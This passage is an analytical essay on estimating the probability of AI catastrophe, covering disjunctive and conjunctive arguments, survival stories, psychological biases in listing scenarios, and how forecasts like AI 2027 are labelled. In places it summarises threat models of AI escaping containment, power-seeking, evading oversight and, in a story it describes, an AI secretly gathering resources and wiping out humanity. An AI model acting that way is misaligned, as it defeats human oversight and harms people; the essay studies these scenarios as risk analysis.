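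To test whether the argument's form had influenced him, Carlsmith cut its six premises to three. He gave these chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and tried to keep his answers consistent. He also treats the result as a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

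Most real risks combine the two forms. Engineers who study nuclear power stations draw them as fault trees, with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An "and" gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur, and an "or" gate means that one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate humanity. Near the top of their tree are six conditions that must all hold:

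- Such an AI is possible.
- Someone builds the version that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make its goals safe.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

The lower levels of the tree include alternatives, such as different ways a project might build the first version. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain. Even without numbers, the tree helps a critic decide which claims to challenge, since refuting any of the six conditions rules out this kind of catastrophe, while refuting one of several alternatives leaves the others possible.

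### How much another route adds

For any list of routes R₁ to Rₙ, the chance that at least one of them happens has a lower and an upper limit:

largest P(Rᵢ) ≤ P(R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₙ) ≤ P(R₁) + P(R₂) + … + P(Rₙ)

The total equals the lower limit if the other routes only ever happen when the likeliest one does. It equals the upper limit if no two routes ever happen together. (When the sum is more than 100%, the upper limit is simply 100%.)

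If five routes to catastrophe are each 10% likely, the chance that at least one happens is between 10% and 50%. If the routes are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one is 41%.

Now suppose that all five routes depend on one premise, such as that AI can become far more capable than people, and that this premise is 20% likely. If the premise is true, each route has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the others. Each route is still 10% likely overall, but the chance that at least one happens is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19.4%. Adding more such routes could never raise that chance above 20%, because none of them can happen if the premise is false.

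| | Five routes | Ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | 41% | 65% |
| Routes that share a premise | 19.4% | 19.98% |

A reader who sees only a list of routes and their probabilities can't tell which row applies. The difference matters for policy as well as for the total. If the five routes are independent, a measure that blocks one of them lowers the total from 41% to 34%. If they share the premise, blocking one lowers it only from 19.4% to 18.8%, because at least one of the others is very likely to happen when the premise is true. In that case it would be much better to keep the premise from becoming true.

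A disjunctive argument therefore gains most from a route that avoids the shared premise. Adding one independent 10% route to the five raises the total from 19.4% to 27%, while adding five more that need the premise raises it by about half a percentage point. Sotala's strongest contribution is a route that avoids the premise. Many earlier arguments assumed that an AI would have to be superintelligent to threaten the world. Sotala points out that it would only need to be good enough at something dangerous, such as biological warfare or manipulating people, and might be unremarkable at everything else. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can't dismiss that route for the same reason.

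The four stories still share some assumptions. In each, for instance, developers build AI systems whose goals conflict, or come to conflict, with human interests. One critic pointed out that Soares's argument similarly assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If that had only a 20% chance of being true, the total probability of catastrophe could not exceed 20%, however many ways there were to lose control of AI. Soares's colleagues think the assumption is close to certain, in which case the limit hardly matters, and listing more ways to lose control won't settle that disagreement.

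Carlsmith's premises probably play a similar role. He says he would feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that even one of them was false. That suggests most of the routes he takes seriously depend on all six.

### Weak routes and padded lists

Each route also has to be plausible by itself. Ten routes with a 0.1% chance each add up to at most 1%. Each route is also a chain of events, so the conjunction rule applies to it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine several routes instead of telling one detailed story, and insist on a separate argument for each link. For example, an account of human extinction has to explain how the initial failure spreads, why nobody stops it, and why the survivors can't recover. They warn that evidence for one link doesn't automatically support the rest. They don't estimate a probability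 of extinction, which is reasonable given how many links they consider uncertain.

A list can also be complete without any of the routes on it being likely. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories cover every possible case. They suggest putting each event in the first category that fits, which stops the categories overlapping and means that the five probabilities add up to the total. But sorting events this way doesn't establish what those probabilities are, just as classifying every death in a lift as accidental or deliberate doesn't show how dangerous lifts are. Critch and Tsimerman note that human survival logically requires preventing all five kinds of event, but this would be true even if their combined probability were one in a million.

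A writer can also pad the list by splitting one route into two, such as by dividing "an AI releases an engineered virus" into viruses that spread through the air and those that spread through water. If the writer splits all five independent routes this way but still gives every item a 10% chance, the total rises from 41% to 65%, although the list covers exactly the same futures. Splitting the steps of a chain has the opposite effect, making a catastrophe look less likely. The unpacking effect makes it easy to pad a list by accident.

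A good check is to ask, for each new route, how likely it is that this route happens and none of the earlier ones do. These probabilities can be added together, like those in the right-hand column of Carlsmith's table. A route that only renames an earlier one adds nothing, because it can't happen without the earlier one.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the disjunctive argument by asking how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. They find four main possibilities. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. In the other two, extremely powerful AI exists. Under alignment, its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Under oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying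 humanity.

Any one of these would be enough for humanity to survive, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues still use this to argue for concern. People tend to object that a story about catastrophe is speculative, but when asked how humanity will survive, they have to defend a story of their own. Each of the four has a serious difficulty. A ban would have to hold everywhere, although every country would gain by breaking it. Oversight would have to be almost perfect for thousands of years, because small risks accumulate.

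To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each of the four stories fails, assuming in each case that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of success gets 6.25%. At 10% each the result is 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. They think 90% is unreasonably confident given the difficulties, and that the real risk is at least 5%. Their simplest argument uses only two numbers. To keep the chance of destruction at or below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did.

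Shared assumptions cause trouble here too, but in the other direction. When routes to catastrophe depend on the same premise, the total risk is lower than it would be if they were independent. When safety measures depend on the same premise, the risk is higher, because they fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives an example. People will probably use AI to watch over AI, and if alignment has failed, they can't trust the watchers. Suppose half of the promising methods of oversight rely on aligned AI. The chance that oversight works after alignment has failed is then 25% instead of 50%, which raises the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is a half.)

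The formula used by Cappelen and colleagues allows for this, since each probability in it already assumes that the earlier stories have failed. Grossi objects to the numbers people would naturally put in. Someone who knows nothing about oversight may think 50% is a neutral choice, forgetting that the estimate is for a world where alignment has already failed.

In the published reply most relevant to disjunctive arguments, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a list of survival stories will tend to overestimate the risk, because humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. For example, many superhuman AIs with their own goals, none under human control, might stop one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as oversight, but in Dung's example people don't detect or disable anything.

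An obvious fix is to add a fifth item called "other survival stories", but Dung replies that nobody can estimate the chance of a group of stories without some idea of what is in it. Grossi shows how much the estimate depends on what the item contains. If the extra item has a 50% chance of success, the estimated risk of destruction falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Padding a list of survival stories is as easy as padding a list of routes to catastrophe.

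Dung's solution is to use both kinds of list. Listing routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound on the risk, since there may be routes that nobody has thought of. Listing survival stories gives an upper bound, since there may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and are happy to add rival AIs as a fifth survival story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend missed the party for a reason that wasn't on it. The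 comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because most people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

Dung's test is useful, but its bounds depend on the probabilities used to calculate them. Grossi's correction raised the supposed upper bound from 6.25% to 9.4% without adding or removing a story. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is higher still, and it covers only power-seeking AI before 2070. Allowing for some differences in how catastrophe is defined, nobody can consistently accept that figure and also give each of the four survival stories a 50% chance, but the test doesn't show which of the two to revise.

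### Failures that combine

In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University and OpenAI, published an essay that puts several kinds of failure side by side. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, asks readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, and considers what might have happened. (He says not to take the year literally.) His answers come in five families, which can overlap:

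- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- AI escapes human control and disempowers people or causes mass harm.
- A small group uses AI to take power in a democracy, or ends up with most of the wealth.
- AI shifts the balance of power between countries towards authoritarian ones.
- Many smaller problems add up to a disaster, which he calls a "hot mess".

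Barak doesn't add up the risks on the list to get a total. He thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, is less sure about biological weapons, and thinks things will more likely than not go well overall. He gives no figures for any of the families. That omission is typical of research on catastrophic AI risk, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject. Such research usually conveys uncertainty through narratives or multiple scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

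Barak guesses that if things do go badly, the hot mess will be the reason. He compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict although none of the countries involved intended that. He outlines one way it might happen. People blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies keep it for their richest clients. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the American government panics and restricts all new models. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

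This outline has at least as many steps as the Toronto story and is no more likely to come true in detail. Barak presents it as a rough sketch of one possibility, and his guess about the hot mess doesn't depend on it. The sketch also exposes a weakness in the usual disjunctive argument, which lists routes that would each lead to catastrophe by themselves. The terrorist attack, the job losses and the shortage of computing power in Barak's story don't do that individually, so such a list would leave them out and miss the danger they pose together.

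However, the hot mess is a catch-all and has some of the problems of "other survival stories". Barak describes it as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". Almost any bad future will have several causes, so a historian could probably put most bad futures in this category afterwards. This makes it hard to test his guess that the hot mess is the most likely kind of failure.

Barak compares the scenarios mainly because preventing one can make another more likely. If a government lets only a few trusted organisations use the best AI, terrorists will find it harder to get hold of, but those organisations will have more power over everyone else. Suppose catastrophic misuse and a seizure of power each have a 10% chance and cannot both happen. Restricting access might cut the first to 4% and raise the second to 17%. The total risk would then rise from 20% to 21%, even though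 the policy had more than halved the risk of misuse it was meant to address.

Grossi describes a similar problem with a ban on AI research. After an alarming accident, governments stop funding the field, but a powerful AI eventually emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Because the research stopped, people understand the system less well and are less likely to oversee it successfully. The arithmetic of survival stories misses this effect, because it assumes that a failed ban leaves the chances of the remaining stories unchanged.

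## Why listing possibilities can inflate the total risk

The probabilities people give for routes to catastrophe depend on how a writer divides up the possibilities. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route at 5%. A writer then describes six routes, no two of which can both happen, and the reader gives each a 3% chance. These estimates add up to 18%, without counting any routes the writer left out.

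These seven answers can't all be right. If the total is 5%, the six routes can average no more than about 0.8% each. If each route has a 3% chance, the total is at least 18%. The arithmetic doesn't show which number to change, and psychologists have found people both overestimating the parts and underestimating the whole.

### Support for a description

In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people's judgements don't work like this, because people judge descriptions instead of events. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the formula:

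P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A is the possibility in question, B is the alternative, and exactly one of them is true. The support for each, s, is how strong a person thinks the evidence for it is. If a reader's support is 5 for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 95 for "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe", they will put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

Support can change with the wording. If A₁ and A₂ are the two forms that A can take, the theory assumes that

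s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In Brenner and Koehler's example, A is Joe flying to Miami this year. People should see more support for A when the question mentions that he might go for business or for pleasure, and more still when they judge each possibility separately and someone adds the results. Similarly, a question that names all six routes to catastrophe might raise the reader's support from 5 to 10, and so the judged probability from 5% to 9.5% (10/105). Asking about each route separately then produces the 18%.

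Listing possibilities might raise people's estimates of the total risk for two reasons. They may not have thought of a possibility until someone mentions it, or they may have thought of it but give it more weight once they see it listed. Only the first is a good reason to raise an estimate of AI risk.

### Doctors who gave a patient 164%

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added conditions and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Their average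 for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% among doctors with the short list.

The list affected the doctors' answers even though both groups knew the total had to be 100%. The experiment also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. If the doctors with the short list had forgotten about appendicitis, the longer list led to better judgements.

In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each about only one of four outcomes. On average, the doctors gave him a 14% chance of dying in hospital, a 26% chance of leaving hospital but dying within a year, a 55% chance of living for one to ten years, and a 69% chance of living more than ten years. These outcomes cover every possibility, but the averages add up to 164%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.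 Doctors hardly need reminding that a heart patient might die soon or live for years, so asking about one outcome probably raised their estimates just by drawing attention to it.

The inflation seems to come from weighing one specific possibility against a vague group of others, rather than from a general tendency to overestimate whatever a researcher asks about. Redelmeier and colleagues tested for that tendency by giving the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99% rather than more than 100%. Someone who reads about a single route to AI catastrophe, by contrast, has only a vague "everything else" to compare it with.

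Strong evidence can make the problem worse. In an earlier experiment that Brenner and Koehler describe, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. When the researchers added information that implicated every suspect more strongly, the total rose further above 100%, though it should have stayed the same because only one suspect could be guilty. Unlike the murder, AI catastrophe may not happen by any of the listed routes, so good evidence for each route can properly raise the total. But a writer who argues well for all six routes should expect readers to overestimate the total by more than if the writer had only named them.

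Listing possibilities can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

### Experts on the future of Quebec

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a similar test he ran on political experts. He divides experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but they do worse in the results reported in the book's chapter on the limits of open-mindedness.

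The chapter concerns the scenario exercises that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up. The experts first answered the simple question, and their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then judged a branching set of scenarios that combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of hostility, and their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 for the foxes. *Mind Wide Open*, a post on the blog Bet On It, adds that foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors.

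Foxes may do worse because they are willing to take unfamiliar stories seriously. A hedgehog who is sure that Canada will hold together gives each break-up scenario almost no probability, so adding more of them barely raises the total. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, more detail made the inflation worse, and the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. AI catastrophe would be an extreme change, and the people most interested in reading six scenarios about it may well be foxes.

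Collins reports that scaling the answers down until they add up to 1, an obvious fix, left the foxes less accurate than before the exercise and no better than the hedgehogs. LeCompte's review suggests this was partly because, when the experts saw that their totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had given in the exercise.

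Those proportions can be misleading, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an expert starts by giving a break-up 30% and a united Canada 70%. After the exercise, the break-up scenarios add up to 90% and the others to 80%. Dividing by the total of 170% makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but a break-up now has a 53% chance, because the exercise raised the break-up estimates more than the others and scaling doesn't undo that.

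The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on the totals. Tetlock used two topics, Canada and the Japanese economy, and Quebec's voters rejected separation by only about one percentage point in 1995. If they had voted the other way, the inflated forecasts might have looked accurate, although probabilities that add up to 1.58 would still have been wrong.

### Training forecasters to use scenarios

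Tetlock later helped run a much larger test, in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

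The forecasters then estimated the chances of real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The table gives average Brier scores from the first year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. A Brier score measures how far forecasts were from what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
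|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Across all the first-year forecasts, people with scenario training did better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. The gap between the two kinds of training may not have lasted. Collins's *Better forecasting* summarises a later study of all four years of training, in which both kinds improved accuracy by about 10%.

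This doesn't contradict the Quebec result, because the scenario course also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving the possible outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistakes Tetlock's experts had made. The tournament shows that people can learn to use scenarios without losing accuracy, at least when they are warned about these mistakes. It doesn't show how scenarios would have affected accuracy without the warning, and few readers of AI stories get one.

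Most of the questions also had two possible answers, and all closed within about 14 months. Forecasters could often look up how similar events had turned out. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so the more successful of the two courses would be harder to apply.

### People also underestimate the whole

The reader's first answer of 5% may have been the mistake. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the chance of the series to be too close to the chance of each event in it. As a result, they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

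Suppose one in ten marbles in a bag is red, and someone draws seven times, putting the marble back each time. The chance of drawing red at least once is 52%, but a person who keeps 10% in mind will guess lower. People can easily make the same mistake about time. Shocks of the kind *AI 2027* leaves out can be unlikely in any one month but likely over three years.

A reader who gives a typical route a 3% chance could estimate the total at 5% by starting from 3% and not adjusting upward enough. Listing the routes would then correct the error. Bar-Hillel's result also means that the same person can overestimate the probability of a single detailed story, in which every step has to happen, and underestimate that of the general claim, which needs only one of several routes.

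People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people were "quite insensitive" to the removal of branches from a fault tree, the kind of diagram that Barrett and Baum drew for AI. If this is also true of AI risk, readers of a report that lists three routes won't give "something else" enough weight to cover the missing ones. They could then underestimate the total risk even if every probability in the report were correct.

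The same study found that people considered a branch more important when it was split into two. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but in Tetlock's exercise detail made the inflation worse. This may be because a story about Alberta joining the United States is easier to believe than a diagram of faults. In a diagram of AI risks, the number of boxes a danger occupies may affect how important it seems more than the amount of detail about it.

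### When examples make an event seem less likely

Support theory predicts that naming some of the forms an event could take never lowers the probability people assign to it, but several experiments have found that it can. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 British and American students short descriptions of people and events. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets".

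All three questions have the same correct answer. Across the full set of descriptions, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one such as horses. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) also found, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, that typical examples made no difference and atypical ones lowered the estimate.

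Hadjichristidis and colleagues favour the explanation that people who hear the name of a category think of its typical members. Naming a typical example therefore adds nothing new, while naming an untypical one may replace the cases they would have thought of. Simply having the word in mind doesn't seem to be enough to produce this effect. Some students studied a list that included "horses" before they answered the question with no example, and their answers averaged 55.0%.

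An unusual example can also raise an estimate if people see stronger evidence for it than for the cases it replaces. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that people generally gave higher probabilities when the examples differed more from one another (*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*). For example, participants thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city".

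People who hear "AI catastrophe" probably think first of a machine that turns against its makers. Critch and Tsimerman's story about robot voters who cover farmland with solar panels is much less typical. People asked to estimate the risk of "robot voters starving humanity, or some other AI catastrophe" might give a lower number than people given no example. Mentioning an engineered virus might raise the estimate, because people already have reasons to fear one. Listing three versions of a rogue machine would probably raise it less than listing a rogue machine, a war between drone fleets and a terrorist attack.

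Listing familiar examples can also lower an estimate. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which listing an event's forms often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of those forms easily. The longer description made the event seem more complicated, and people took that as a sign that it was unlikely. A list of routes may therefore raise the estimate of someone new to AI risk and lower that of someone who has been reading about it for years.

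These results are mostly evidence against the first step in support theory's inequality, in which people read some examples and then judge the whole once. The doctors in Tel Aviv, the experts on Quebec and the reader who reached 18% all judged each possibility separately. A writer who wants to avoid inflating the risk should be most suspicious of a total reached by adding separate judgements.

### Asking for the total first

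A list of dangers corrects an underestimate when it includes one that readers hadn't considered, but it creates an overestimate when it leads them to assign a higher probability to one they had already taken into account. The same list can do both, so it helps to know which dangers readers had in mind before they saw it.

A survey could measure this inflation by asking readers for their total estimate, and which routes they have in mind, before showing them the list. Suppose the reader with the 5% estimate had thought of three of the six routes. After reading the list, they give each of the six routes 3%, so the original three now add up to 9%. Judging the routes separately has multiplied their estimate for those three by 1.8. If it has inflated the three new routes by the same factor, their 9% should also be 5%, and the corrected total is 10% rather than 18%.

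This correction is rough because it assumes that 5% was a good estimate for the first three routes, which Bar-Hillel's result gives some reason to doubt, and that the original figure didn't account for the new routes at all. But it lets the reader adjust the estimate for what they have learned without accepting the full 18%.

Asking for the total first doesn't prevent inflation by itself. Tetlock's experts answered the simple question before they saw the branches, and still gave probabilities that totaled 158%. The first answer is useful mainly because comparing it with the later total reveals the contradiction. Someone who had just learned of a serious danger would be wrong to return automatically to their first answer, as the hedgehogs tended to do.

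Listing good outcomes should lower the judged probability of catastrophe. Naming the routes to catastrophe raised the reader's support for it from 5 to 10, which raised the judged probability to 9.5% (10/105) under support theory's formula. If a list of ways to avoid catastrophe also doubled the support for that side, from 95 to 190, the probability would return to 5% (10/200). The four survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne could serve as such a list. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities described at the same level of detail instead of comparing one diagnosis with everything else.

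Whoever writes the list still has a lot of influence over the estimate. Four good outcomes and six bad ones may produce a different answer from six good and four bad, and there is no natural number of good or bad outcomes to include. Equal numbers wouldn't be neutral, since some outcomes will be more familiar or vivid than others. Asking for frequencies may help a little, because Tversky and Koehler found less inflation when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. A survey could ask people to divide 1,000 imagined futures among good and bad outcomes, with the bad outcomes listed separately for half of the respondents and grouped together for the other half. Comparing the two halves' totals for catastrophe would show how much the list affected the result.

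## Labels such as "one of many ways" and "not a prediction"

A label is the easiest remedy, since the writer only has to add a few words to a finished story. Someone who puts "one of many ways" above the Toronto story hopes readers will neither expect those exact events nor dismiss the danger because the events are unlikely. But the usual labels mean different things, and a label that prevents one of these errors can encourage the other.

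### What each label claims

| Label | What the writer claims | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| One of many ways | Other routes lead to the same outcome | How likely the routes are, separately or together |
| Not a prediction | Nothing about how likely the story is | Whether the writer thinks it likely or nearly impossible |
| Our best guess | No other single course of events is more likely | Whether that means a 30% chance or a 0.01% chance |
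| A recommendation | People should try to make this happen | Whether they will try, and whether it would work |
| Fiction | The writer made up the people and events | Whether the writer believes the general claim |

A writer who calls the Toronto story "one of many ways" AI could cause a catastrophe is claiming that there are many. This is a disjunctive argument that doesn't list the routes, and it gives a reader who rejects the story a reason to stay worried. Kokotajlo and colleagues call *AI 2027* "one of many possible futures", which has nearly the opposite effect. Many of the other futures may turn out well, so the phrase doesn't give a reader who rejects the story a reason to stay worried.

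The label "not a prediction" may stop readers from expecting the story to come true. But someone who already doubted the general claim could take the label as an admission that the writer doubts the claim too, when the writer has only declined to say how likely the story is.

One label rarely fits a whole text. On the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan suggested to Eli Lifland that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was mostly a forecast of what governments would do and partly wishful thinking about alignment, while the group's next scenario would be wishful thinking about governments and a forecast of technical progress. Lifland thought this was a good way to put it. The group calls that scenario, *AI 2040*, a recommendation, but on this account its technical part is a forecast, and critics can reasonably judge it as one.

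### A best guess that will probably be wrong

In the foreword to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They also call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go.

These statements are consistent. Suppose the future could take 1,000 courses. One has a 2% chance, and the other 999 have about 0.1% each. A forecaster who has to pick one should pick the first, because it is about 20 times as likely as any other, but that pick still has a 98% chance of being wrong.

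AI 2027 also expresses much more confidence in some parts of its story than in others. Up to the end of 2026, it relies heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research, and a box beside the story warns that the authors' uncertainty increases substantially. During 2027, the story's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. AI 2027 describes this pace as roughly the authors' median guess, but says it could plausibly be about five times faster or slower, which would mean ten weeks or five years instead of one year.

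AI Futures Project's *About Us* says the group's tabletop exercises start in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". When the story reaches the committee's vote in October, the authors compare their task to predicting the moves of a far better chess player, and write that they are "not particularly attached" to this scenario. Agent-4, the leaked memo, the vote and both endings come after April. The label "best guess" therefore covers both an opening that the authors would defend in some detail and a catastrophe in which they have much less confidence.

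*AI 2027* isn't labelled as fiction because it was meant to be checked. It argues that concrete predictions make it possible to work out years later who was right. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander checks the scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He jokes that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists the exceptions. The USA restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the game Diplomacy about three years earlier than forecast, and an expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. The 2021 scenario was false as an exact course of events, but Alexander still counts it as a success because so many of its separate forecasts were close. Labelling a scenario "not a prediction" would protect its writer from blame for errors like these, but it would also make it harder to give credit for the accurate forecasts.

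### How the most likely year can come before the median

The date in *AI 2027* needed more explaining than anything else in it. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its first footnote mentioned that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. On 22 November 2025, the authors added a paragraph to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". It explains that they don't know exactly when anyone will build general AI, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

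An invented forecast from 2025 shows how the two can differ.

| When general AI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 7% | 54% |
| 2031 | 5% | 59% |
| Later, or never | 41% | |

If no later year has more than a 5% chance, the mode is 2027. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving odds of more than three to one that general AI won't exist by the end of that year. The median is later than the mode because general AI could arrive decades after 2027 but at most a few years before it.

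The mode can also jump when the forecaster has barely changed their mind. Moving five percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2028 makes 2028 the mode and leaves the median at 2030.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the medians in April 2025 were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026 they had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. But Lifland told AXRP that both of their most likely years were still around 2028 or 2029. Comparing the 2027 in the title of *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo's new median, as the Washington Post did, overstates how far his forecast moved, because the first is a mode and the second is a median.

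A story's timeline can also be too short because its writer chose a typical length for every stage. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. One year is the mode and the median for each stage, so a careful writer allows two years in total. If the stages are independent, there is a 36% chance that they take two years, a 48% chance that they take seven, and a 16% chance that they take 12. The median total is therefore seven years.

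Lifland's forecasts have a milder version of this gap. His median date for AI that can fully automate coding is about 2032, and his median date for general AI is about three years later, but his median for the time between them is only about 15 months. He attributes the difference to adding two forecasts that both have a long tail of late dates. A story that used the median time for each step would reach general AI before Lifland's median date, although every step would look moderate.

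### A confident title and a disclaimed story

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a label to separate the outcome it predicts from the path it describes. The first part argues that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like current methods. The second part is a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its maker, the company Galvanic, secretly gathers resources and wipes out humanity.

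On the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction". They accept that its details make the exact path very unlikely, but think the outcome can be easier to predict than the path. In the book, they describe the fate of humanity after superintelligence as an "easy call" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*) and the timing and order of events as hard calls.

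The book can consistently claim confidence in the outcome while disclaiming the path, as it does. If 900 out of 1,000 equally likely courses of events end in extinction, each has a 0.1% chance and extinction has a 90% chance. But the label can't show that 900 of them end in extinction rather than nine. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they write that the case rests on the arguments in the first part. They say that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but that they had no room for them. Instead, they briefly suggest other ways such a story could start: AI might gain a better long-term memory, stall for years until someone finds a new method, or improve so gradually that nobody notices when it becomes able to push people aside.

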